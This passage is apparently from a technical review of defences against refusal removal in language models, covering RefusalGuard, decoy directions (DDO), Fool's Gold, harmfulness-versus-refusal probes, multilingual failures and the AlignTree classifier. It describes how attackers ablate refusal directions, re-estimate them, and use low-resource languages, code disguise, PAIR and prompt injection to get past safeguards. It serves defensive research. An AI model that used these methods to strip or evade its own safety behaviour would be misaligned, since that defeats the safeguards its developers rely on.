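Holding one direction in place prevented between half and three-quarters of the increase, and the models still learned the reasoning task about as well. The safety examples also helped, but alone they lowered Llama2-7B's rate only to 35.3%. All of these rates may be somewhat too high, because Du and colleagues counted any answer without a standard refusal phrase as a successful attack.

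### How RefusalGuard protects a subspace

Asif and Amiri (2026), in *RefusalGuard*, extend this idea to several directions. Their method has four steps:

1. At each chosen layer of the original model, find a refusal cone and put its perpendicular basis vectors side by side in a matrix B. These vectors stay fixed from then on. The published measurements show four of them.
2. Freeze the model's weights. Instead of changing them, learn a small edit δ that is added to the activations at chosen layers and tokens.
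3. Compute BBᵀδ, the part of each edit that lies in the space spanned by the refusal directions.
4. Train the edits to do the new task while keeping that part small.

The loss is:

L = L_task + λ × (average of ‖BBᵀδ‖²)

Suppose an activation has three entries, the first two of which correspond to the refusal directions, and a harmful prompt produces the activation (3, 4, 5). An edit of (1, −1, 2) would change the activation to (4, 3, 7) and incur a penalty of 1² + (−1)² = 2. An edit of (0, 0, 5) would move the activation further, to (3, 4, 10), but incur no penalty because it leaves the first two entries unchanged.

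The method computes the penalty on the fine-tuning data. If those are all medical questions, it doesn't directly check the edits' effect on harmful prompts, so the protection depends on the edits affecting both kinds of prompt similarly. The penalty also covers only the edit made at each layer. An edit at layer 10 that avoids the refusal directions there could still change the activation along them at layer 20, since Wollschläger and colleagues found that perpendicular directions can affect each other in later layers. ProCon would detect that change because it compares the activations with the original model's at every layer.

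### What RefusalGuard achieved

Asif and Amiri first fine-tuned five chat models from the Gemma 2, Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.1 families on just ten harmful examples. With LoRA, attack success on three sets of harmful requests rose to between 68% and 79%. With RefusalGuard, it was between 0.8% and 6.7%. They also tested circuit breakers and RepBend, which trains a model to separate its activations on safe and unsafe text. The results for Llama-3.1-8B, averaged over the three sets, were:

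| Method | Attack success | Answers rated most harmful | Accuracy on GSM8K (mathematics) |
|---|---|---|---|
| LoRA | 71.5% | 67.2% | 76.0% |
| Circuit breakers | 23.8% | 34.2% | 73.0% |
| RepBend | 12.3% | 27.8% | 70.5% |
| RefusalGuard | 1.6% | 25.7% | 67.0% |

With RefusalGuard, the model supposedly refused more than 98% of the requests, yet a quarter of its answers received a harmfulness rating at or near the maximum. Asif and Amiri don't explain this apparent contradiction. By the harmfulness ratings, RefusalGuard is only slightly better than RepBend, and its mathematics score is lower.

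The tests with harmless data are closer to what most users do:

| Model and training data | Attack success, LoRA | Attack success, RefusalGuard | Task accuracy, LoRA | Task accuracy, RefusalGuard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, mathematics | 34–39% | 4–5% | 81.0% | 79.3% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, medical questions | 33–38% | 4–5% | 79.2% | 77.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, general instructions | 35–40% | 5–6% | 82.7% | 80.4% |
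| Gemma-2-2B, mathematics | 39–46% | 5–7% | 78.0% | 74.3% |

Losing two to four points of accuracy seems acceptable if the model keeps most of its refusals. However, LoRA changes the weights while RefusalGuard edits activations, so the comparison doesn't show how much the penalty contributes. A separate test on Llama-3.1-8B does, because it used the same kind of edits with and without the penalty. Attack success was 41% without the penalty, 12% with λ at 0.1, and 7% with λ at 0.5, which matches the rate before fine-tuning. The average task score dropped from 78.1% without the penalty to 77.2% and 74.9%, respectively.

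Asif and Amiri also measured the cosine similarity between activations on harmful prompts and their projection onto the refusal subspace. It fell from 0.91 to 0.63 without the penalty, but only to 0.84 with it. This fits their account, but the starting value of 0.91 is surprisingly high, because it would put about 83% of an activation's squared length in four directions out of 4,096. In Coalson and Hong's defended Llama3-8B, each direction had a similarity of at most 0.08.

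Another measurement can't be right as printed. Asif and Amiri report that fine-tuning without the penalty concentrated activity in one of the four directions, raising its average share from 31% to 53%. At a share of 53%, the entropy (a measure of how evenly the activity is spread) could be at most 1.21, but they report 1.25. I would rely more on the penalty's effect on attack success than on their explanation of why it works.

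### Whether protecting several directions is better than protecting one

Nobody seems to have directly compared protecting one direction with protecting several. Asif and Amiri describe an experiment that varies the number of protected directions, but they report no results from it. ProCon, which protects one direction, left more harmful answers after harmless fine-tuning than Asif and Amiri's method did, but Du and colleagues used different data and included jailbreaks in their tests. The two methods also measure change differently, so even a test on the same data wouldn't isolate the effect of the number of directions.

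Protecting several directions may add only a modest benefit over protecting one. Wang and colleagues found that one direction was enough to control safety refusals in two ordinary chat models, so holding that direction in place might preserve most refusals. In principle, though, protecting more directions means the defender doesn't have to identify the single most important one exactly.

A more basic worry is that safety may not have a subspace of its own. *Safety Subspaces are Not Linearly Distinct* (2025) examined five Llama and Qwen models and found that subspaces taken from safety training amplified useful and harmful behaviour alike, and that harmful prompts did not activate a distinct region. RefusalGuard can still work if the protected directions also serve other purposes, but protecting them will then limit how well the model learns what the user wants, and each added direction could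 limit it further.

RefusalGuard also works only if whoever fine-tunes the model applies it. A hospital adapting a public model could use it, and a company that fine-tunes models for customers could impose it. Someone who wants to remove refusal would leave the penalty out.

### How decoys mislead an estimate

Muhamed and colleagues designed DDO for models whose weights are public. The method repurposes a small group of neurons, as few as one per chosen layer, to respond to the refusal direction by adding a large signal perpendicular to it. Harmful prompts then differ from harmless ones mainly in this added signal, the decoy, so the difference between their mean activations points towards the decoy instead of the direction that causes refusal.

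Suppose the first entry of an activation triggers refusal. Harmless prompts give (0, 0) and harmful prompts give (1, 0), so the difference in means matches the trigger direction. If a decoy adds 10 to the second entry for harmful prompts, the difference in means becomes (1, 10), which has a cosine similarity of only about 0.1 with the trigger direction. Removing (1, 10) as a direction from (1, 0) leaves about (0.99, −0.10), so the model would still refuse.

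Refusal survives only if the decoy is weaker when the attacker removes the estimated direction than it was when they estimated it. This may be why linear decoys fail. If the decoy is always ten times the refusal component, every harmful prompt lies along (1, 10), and removing that direction also removes the refusal signal. Against one linear design that Muhamed and colleagues tried, attacks still succeeded 92% of the time.

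DDO's neurons respond roughly to the square of the refusal component. If removal in earlier layers halves that component, the decoy shrinks to a quarter, and the activation changes from (1, 10) to (0.5, 2.5). Removing the direction (1, 10) then leaves about (0.25, −0.02), so some of the refusal signal still reaches later layers.

The choice of decoy directions also matters. Muhamed and colleagues optimise them against a simulated removal, using 128 harmful and 128 harmless prompts and keeping the model's original weights frozen. In Llama-3-8B, attacks succeeded 72% of the time with random perpendicular decoys, compared with 1.8% with the optimised ones.

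### Spreading decoys over several directions

A single strong decoy may not help if someone removes several directions at once. Muhamed and colleagues prove a limit on how much the removed directions can overlap with the refusal directions. For a removal of the k strongest differences between harmful and harmless prompts:

overlap ≤ ρ_R / (σ_k − ρ)

Here σ_k is the strength of the k-th strongest decoy, ρ is the strength of all the other differences, and ρ_R is the strength of the refusal signal among them. An overlap of 0 means the removed directions are perpendicular to refusal, and an overlap of 1 means they include a refusal direction. The limit applies only if σ_k is greater than ρ.

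The guarantee therefore depends on the weakest of the first k decoys. Strong decoys can disrupt the model, so suppose the defender has a fixed budget B, with σ₁² + σ₂² + … ≤ B². The first k squared strengths are each at least σ_k², so kσ_k² can't exceed B², and

σ_k ≤ B/√k

The defender reaches this maximum by giving all k decoys the same strength. For example, let B = 10, ρ = 1 and ρ_R = 0.8:

| Strengths of four decoys | Maximum overlap if one direction is removed | Maximum overlap if four are removed |
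|---|---|---|
| 10, 0, 0, 0 | 0.09 | no guarantee |
| 8, 4, 4, 2 | 0.11 | 0.80 |
| 5, 5, 5, 5 | 0.20 | 0.20 |

An even spread across directions gives the best guarantee if an attacker removes four directions and the worst if the attacker removes one, so a defender has to guess how many the attacker will remove.

The experiments only partly support this. As Muhamed and colleagues increased the number of decoys per layer in Llama-3-8B from one to four, attack success after removing a single direction rose from 10% to 27%, as the theory predicts, but with eight decoys it fell to 14%. After removing sixteen directions, attack success was 5% with one decoy and 2% with more, a difference of only a few answers. A separate test of a single-decoy version gave 39% after removing sixteen directions, so the evidence on larger removals is inconsistent.

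The decoys were also far from equal in strength. Muhamed and colleagues report strengths for only one four-decoy model after making the neurons respond differently: 82.6, 5.6, 1.6 and 1.2. Their total was smaller than the single-decoy model's leading strength of 158.8, so the budget wasn't fixed. The experiment therefore didn't really test spreading the budget evenly, though the proof is sound.

### DDO's results and cost

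DDO reduced attack success in Llama-3-8B from 85.1% to 1.8% when the attack removed a difference in means at each layer. Attack success was between 1.1% and 18.1% for six trained defences. With DDO, the model answered 91.6% of the safe XSTest questions, down from 94.8%, and its MT-Bench score fell from 7.89 to 7.38. Also removing an over-refusal direction raised the share of safe questions answered to 99.2%. DDO kept attack success at or below 8% on twelve other models from several families, with up to 24 billion parameters.

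One DDO run takes about two minutes on a single graphics processor, while training the rival defences took 1 to 15 hours. Muhamed and colleagues therefore describe DDO as 30 to 450 times faster per configuration. The total time saved is proportionally smaller, because they tried 30 configurations of DDO on each main model and usually three to five of each rival.

DDO gave mixed protection against other attacks. An automated tool that searches for effective weight edits succeeded 18% of the time against DDO, 88.7% against the original model and 1.3% against RepBend. DDO reduced GCG's success rate from 27.7% to 1.7%, but PAIR's only from 55.1% to 37.5%. Muhamed and colleagues suggest that attacks like PAIR rely on changing the meaning of a request, which decoys don't prevent.

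### What happens when someone estimates the direction again

DDO does much worse against an attacker who estimates the direction again after each removal. Muhamed and colleagues tested a version with eight groups of decoys on Llama-3-8B for up to eight rounds. Attack success rose from 0% after the first round to 28% after the third and 65% after the fifth. Russinovich cites the 65% figure as a limitation of the method. In the undefended model, attack success peaked at 73%, so the decoys mostly delayed the attack. A separately tuned version reached 75%.

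The delay had some value because each removal also damages the model. By the time attack success reached 65%, the MT-Bench score had fallen from 7.67 to 6.17. In the undefended model, the first removal raised attack success to 73% and left the score at 7.47. Still, an attacker might well accept a somewhat less capable model.

The mathematical guarantee doesn't cover this case, since it applies to one fixed comparison of harmful and harmless prompts. Muhamed and colleagues also assume that the attacker doesn't fine-tune the model and has no copy from before the decoys were added. Most models that are already public don't meet the second assumption, because an attacker could use the original instead, so DDO is better suited to a model's first release.

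### Keeping, hiding and multiplying refusal directions

RefusalGuard tries to preserve a model's existing refusal directions during fine-tuning, DDO makes them harder to find, and Coalson and Hong's training for redundancy tries to add more. If a model has only one working way to refuse, neither RefusalGuard nor DDO gives it another, so it has nothing to fall back on once someone finds that one. Only training for redundancy is meant to let the model refuse without it. Varied openings, which Labunets tested, and extended refusals may also spread refusal over more directions, but neither method requires the model to have backups.

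The number of directions therefore means something different in each case. In RefusalGuard, it is how much of the activation space fine-tuning has to avoid, while in DDO it is the number of decoys, which are not meant to trigger refusal. A defence could use eight directions in either way and still leave the model with one way to refuse.

The methods could complement each other. Ordinary fine-tuning doesn't train a model to keep backup directions that the new task doesn't use, so a model with several working ways to refuse might need something like RefusalGuard to retain them. Decoys could make each of those directions harder to find. But a decoy changes the activations that other methods rely on, so a developer would have to test whether the benefits add up.

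Russinovich instead assumes that an attacker will succeed in removing refusal. Fool's Gold trains a model to behave normally until refusal is removed, and then to give plausible answers that contain a critical error. For seven of the eight models tested, 51% to 90% of the attacked model's answers to hazardous requests contained a flaw that a judge considered fatal to the procedure. Attackers could still recover some correct procedures by comparing many answers. The method also doesn't protect against ordinary jailbreak prompts, because they leave the refusal mechanism in place.

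## Harmful requests that the model does not recognise

A refusal direction can stop a harmful request only if the request activates it. In the earlier toy model with the either-or rule, a disguised or translated request might give (0, 0), like a harmless prompt, and the model would answer it. Adding ten more triggers would not help, because they would also stay at zero.

How often this happens depends on how a model registers harm, which seems to be partly separate from how it refuses.

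### Harmfulness and refusal as separate signals

Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, compared activations at the last token of the user's instruction with those at the last token before the answer. Only formatting tokens lie between the two. They chose these positions because models refused the same harmful requests much less often without the formatting tokens.

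When a model behaves correctly, it refuses harmful requests and answers harmless ones, so its mistakes are more useful for telling harmfulness and refusal apart. The researchers looked at harmful requests that Llama and Qwen models had answered and harmless ones they had refused. At the end of the instruction, the activations for these requests were closer to those for other requests in the same category, harmful or harmless. At the end of the prompt, they were closer to those for requests with the same outcome, answered or refused.

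This evidence is inconclusive because, as Zhao and colleagues point out, the model may have misclassified those requests. The activations at the end of the prompt could then still track whether the model classifies a request as harmful. The researchers therefore intervened on the activations with a harmfulness direction from the first position and a refusal direction from the second. Adding either direction made the models refuse harmless requests, though the researchers' slides give a cosine similarity between the two of only about 0.1 in Llama 2.

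To tell the directions apart, the researchers followed each request with a question about whether it could cause harm. The model had to answer "Certainly" or "No":

| Request | Usual answer | Harmfulness direction changed | Refusal direction added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless | No | Certainly (direction added) | No |
| Harmful | Certainly | No (direction subtracted) | No |

Adding the harmfulness direction made the model less likely to answer "No", so the direction probably changes how the model assesses the request. If it only made the model decline, "No" would have become more likely. The evidence about the refusal direction is weaker, because adding it may simply make the word "No" more likely, which would hide any change in the assessment.

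The harmfulness signal stayed strong under some jailbreaks and largely survived fine-tuning that taught a model to accept harmful requests. Zhao and colleagues used it to build a detector called Latent Guard, which identified 75% of persuasion-based jailbreaks of Qwen2, compared with 17.8% for Llama Guard 3, a separate model trained to detect harmful content. *Quantifying Large Language Model Attacks Through the Lens of Model Cognition* reports that simple classifiers can detect harmful prompts from intermediate activations with up to 99% accuracy, even when the model then complies.

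### Linking recognition to refusal

If a model recognises harm but doesn't refuse, training might connect the two. Chua and colleagues tried this with a method called HARC. Let p_harm and p_ref be the cosine similarities between a prompt's activations and the harmfulness and refusal directions, each at its own token position. For a harmful prompt, the loss includes:

L = max(0, m − p_harm) + max(0, m − p_ref)

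The penalty term for harmful prompts is zero only when both similarities are at least m. For harmless prompts, a similar term penalises any positive similarity. HARC applies the same idea to the first 32 tokens of the answer, because a model sometimes detects harm in the answer it is writing after failing to detect it in the prompt.

These are the attack success rates, with the averages covering four attacks:

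| Training | Llama-3.1-8B, average | Llama-3.1-8B, CodeAttack | Qwen-2.5-7B, average | Qwen-2.5-7B, CodeAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 43.0% | 35.0% | 63.2% | 41.7% |
| Refusal training on the same data | 15.7% | 45.5% | 25.7% | 50.5% |
| HARC | 9.2% | 29.0% | 13.3% | 34.0% |

HARC worked well overall but did little against CodeAttack. Even after training, the model's activations on CodeAttack prompts stayed close to its activations on harmless prompts. Chua and colleagues say that defences like theirs "lose their anchor" when the model doesn't recognise the harm.

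Their explanation is that the loss has almost no gradient when an activation is perpendicular to both directions. This can't be right, because the gradient of a cosine similarity is largest there. A more likely reason is that the training data contained few harmful requests disguised as code. If so, the model might learn to recognise them from examples. Combining HARC with preference training did reduce CodeAttack's success rate to 6% in Llama, but only to 19% in Qwen.

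### The same request in different languages

A model may recognise a harmful request in one language and miss it in another. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) found in *Refusal Direction is Universal Across Safety-Aligned Languages* that refusal directions were nearly parallel across languages. Removing the English direction disabled refusal in most of the 14 languages they tested. Yet an unmodified Llama 3.1 8B complied with 82.9% of harmful requests in Yoruba, compared with 1.9% in English.

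The researchers attribute such gaps to weaker separation between harmful and harmless prompts outside English. Their separation score does not fully predict compliance. Llama scored lower in German (0.22) than in Yoruba (0.32), yet it complied with only 3.5% of requests in German. Adding the English refusal direction to Gemma 2 9B reduced compliance to zero in most languages, but only from 58% to 28% in Yoruba.

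Ifebi, Kong and Mehrotra (2026), in *Minionese*, examined where refusal breaks down in Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Aya-Expanse-8B, a model built for multilingual use. They took 385 harmful requests and wrote a harmless counterpart for each, keeping the sentence structure but replacing the harmful phrase. They then translated both sets into languages from four tiers, which reflect how much training data is available:

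| Tier | Languages |
|---|---|
| 1 | English, Spanish, Chinese, German, French |
| 2 | Arabic, Russian, Korean, Japanese |
| 3 | Turkish, Indonesian, Hindi, Swahili |
| 4 | Yoruba, Zulu, Scottish Gaelic, Guaraní, Javanese |

With ordinary translations, attack success in Llama rose from about 8% in Tier 1 to nearly 80% in Tier 4. The Tier 4 averages were about 55% for Qwen and 35% for Aya. Attack success in Swahili was much higher than expected for its tier, at 96% in Qwen and 95% in Aya.

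These figures probably overstate the danger. Ifebi and colleagues counted any coherent answer that wasn't a refusal as a success, so a model could misunderstand a request in Guaraní, write something useless and still count as jailbroken.

They also tested requests that mixed languages, changed script or went through repeated machine translation. Some of these results look doubtful. Converting Yoruba requests to the Latin alphabet reduced attack success in Qwen from 75% to 0%, but Yoruba already uses that alphabet. An error in preparing or scoring the prompts seems more likely than a real effect.

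### Two ways for refusal to fail

To measure harm recognition, Ifebi and colleagues trained a linear classifier for each language and layer to distinguish harmful from harmless prompts. They scored it by how often it ranked a random harmful prompt above a random harmless one, so guessing would give 0.5. To measure refusal, they estimated a direction r̂ from English prompts that the model had refused or answered. They assumed that the model refuses when an activation h extends far enough along it:

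r̂ · h > τ

where τ is a threshold.

In Tiers 1 to 3, the classifiers scored at least 0.85, even for some languages in which the models often complied. Ifebi and colleagues conclude that the models register the harm in these languages, but that the signal doesn't extend far enough along the refusal direction to trigger refusal, which they call subthreshold activation. In Yoruba and Zulu, the scores approached chance in the later layers, which suggests that the models barely registered the harm, a problem the researchers call semantic recovery failure.

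The distinction is useful, but the evidence for it is only correlational. Each pair differs only in the harmful phrase, so a classifier can tell the two sets apart by their words. A high score therefore shows that the activations contain the relevant information, but not that the model treats the request as harmful. When the researchers classified the failures layer by layer, most were mixed, with both signals weak. A better test would be to add a harmfulness direction to the model's activations on Swahili prompts and check whether refusals return.

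### Refusal directions across languages

Ifebi and colleagues also fitted a five-dimensional refusal cone for each model. Unlike Wollschläger and colleagues, they didn't choose directions by their effect on refusal. They looked for perpendicular directions with a large gap between harmful and harmless activations in English and other languages:

| Model | First direction, English | First direction, other languages | Second direction, other languages |
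|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 9.7 | 5.3 | −0.9 |
| Aya-Expanse-8B | 6.1 | 3.8 | −0.4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 2.8 | 0.75 | near zero or negative |

A negative gap means that harmless prompts extend further along the direction than harmful ones. Steering with such a direction could make the model refuse harmless requests instead of harmful ones. The third to fifth directions did no better on average, and in Tier 4 even the first had a gap near zero. Ifebi and colleagues conclude that refusal is effectively one-dimensional across languages.

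Part of this result may follow from the method. The gap is probably the difference between average components, in which case it can't be large along many perpendicular directions. With the earlier difference in means of (3, 4), the gap is 5 along (0.6, 0.8) and zero along the perpendicular direction (−0.8, 0.6). But Wollschläger and colleagues found directions perpendicular to the difference in means that still controlled refusal. It is therefore unclear whether the later directions can trigger refusal in other languages, and adding them to non-English prompts would help settle this.

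### Which failures more directions could fix

A multi-direction defence could help when a harmful request activates the refusal directions too weakly to trigger a refusal. Suppose a harmful request in Swahili gives (0.5, 0.1) in the toy model, which refuses only if at least one entry exceeds 0.8. Training could strengthen the response along the first direction or add a direction that responds to how harm appears in Swahili. But another direction learned from English might respond as weakly as the first two, which would fit ReFAT's failures in Italian.

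More than one direction may not even be necessary, since DeepRefusal's single-direction training held up well in five languages besides English.

If the model barely detects the harm, more refusal directions won't help it decide which requests to refuse. A defender could add a refusal direction to every prompt, which may explain the partial improvement in Yoruba, but the model might then refuse harmless requests too. Steering only on harmful prompts would require the harm detection that the model lacks. Ifebi and colleagues say a repair has to improve harm detection itself. A developer could train the model on harmful and harmless requests in that language, or translate requests into English before checking them.

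### AlignTree's combination of signals

A defence can also look for harm in activations without relying on refusal alone. Goren, Katz and Wolf (2026), in *AlignTree*, built a small classifier that reads a model's activations on a prompt and blocks the prompt if it looks harmful. It takes two kinds of input:

- **Refusal:** how far the activation at the last token extends along one refusal direction, measured at every layer.
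- **Harmful content:** probability estimates from support vector machines, which learn to separate labelled harmful and harmless prompts. With the version Goren and colleagues use, the boundary between the two can be curved, whereas a threshold on a single direction gives a flat one.

Goren and colleagues trained a support vector machine for each layer at each of eight token positions, then kept the most accurate ones, numbering half the model's layers. For a 32-layer model, that means training 256 and keeping 16, which gives the final classifier 48 inputs. The classifier is a random forest, which combines the predictions of 50 small decision trees. They set its threshold to favour precision, so that few of the prompts it blocks are harmless.

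To see what each signal contributes, they trained versions with different inputs. These are the attack success rates on requests for malware and on prompt injections, which tell a model to disregard its earlier instructions:

| Inputs to the classifier | Qwen2.5-0.5B, malware | Qwen2.5-0.5B, injection | Llama-3.1-8B, malware | Llama-3.1-8B, injection | Gemma-3-12B, malware | Gemma-3-12B, injection |
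|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No classifier | 91% | 50% | 9% | 43% | 24% | 50% |
| One refusal direction | 89% | 52% | 5% | 44% | 21% | 54% |
| Several refusal directions | 29% | 53% | 4% | 32% | 25% | 53% |
| Harmful-content signals only | 33% | 46% | 2% | 20% | 26% | 37% |
| One refusal direction and harmful-content signals | 4% | 41% | 5% | 18% | 10% | 40% |

Strengthening several refusal directions worked much better than strengthening one for malware requests to Qwen, but it did not help with injections on Qwen and did not help Gemma. Adding the harmful-content signals to a single refusal direction usually helped more than adding other refusal directions. Refusal directions mainly track whether a model is about to refuse, so they contain little information when the model rarely refuses. Goren and colleagues say a single direction nearly failed on Qwen because Qwen's initial safety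 training was weak. The support vector machines learn from labels instead, so they can use information about harm that doesn't lead the model to refuse.

The curved boundaries help less consistently. Replacing them with linear ones raised attack success on malware to 61% in Qwen but lowered it to 8% in Gemma. Much of the benefit may come from learning a separate harm signal, whatever the shape of its boundary.

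AlignTree also reduced PAIR's success rate from 51% to 6% in Qwen, from 14% to 9% in Llama and from 36% to 10% in Gemma, though its training data included other PAIR prompts. It barely helped the smaller Gemma models against malware requests and injections. For example, the success rate of malware requests in Gemma-3-4B fell only from 31% to 29%.

AlignTree takes about three minutes to train on one graphics processor, and its classifier needs no second language model. It cut the time Llama took to process 100 malware requests from 175 seconds to 87, because blocked requests don't need an answer, but it raised the time for a set of harmless questions from 16 seconds to 22. AlignTree didn't increase refusals on four sets of harmless questions, but these tested common sense and science, so they provide little evidence about safe requests that resemble dangerous ones.

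In a test with 39 prompts from an attack that adapts to each model, AlignTree blocked every prompt that otherwise succeeded. There were only four or five of these per model, and the attack apparently didn't try to evade the classifier. Someone who downloads the weights can also run the model without AlignTree, so the classifier is most useful to a company that runs the model on its own machines. Even then, it only helps with requests whose harm leaves some trace in the activations.
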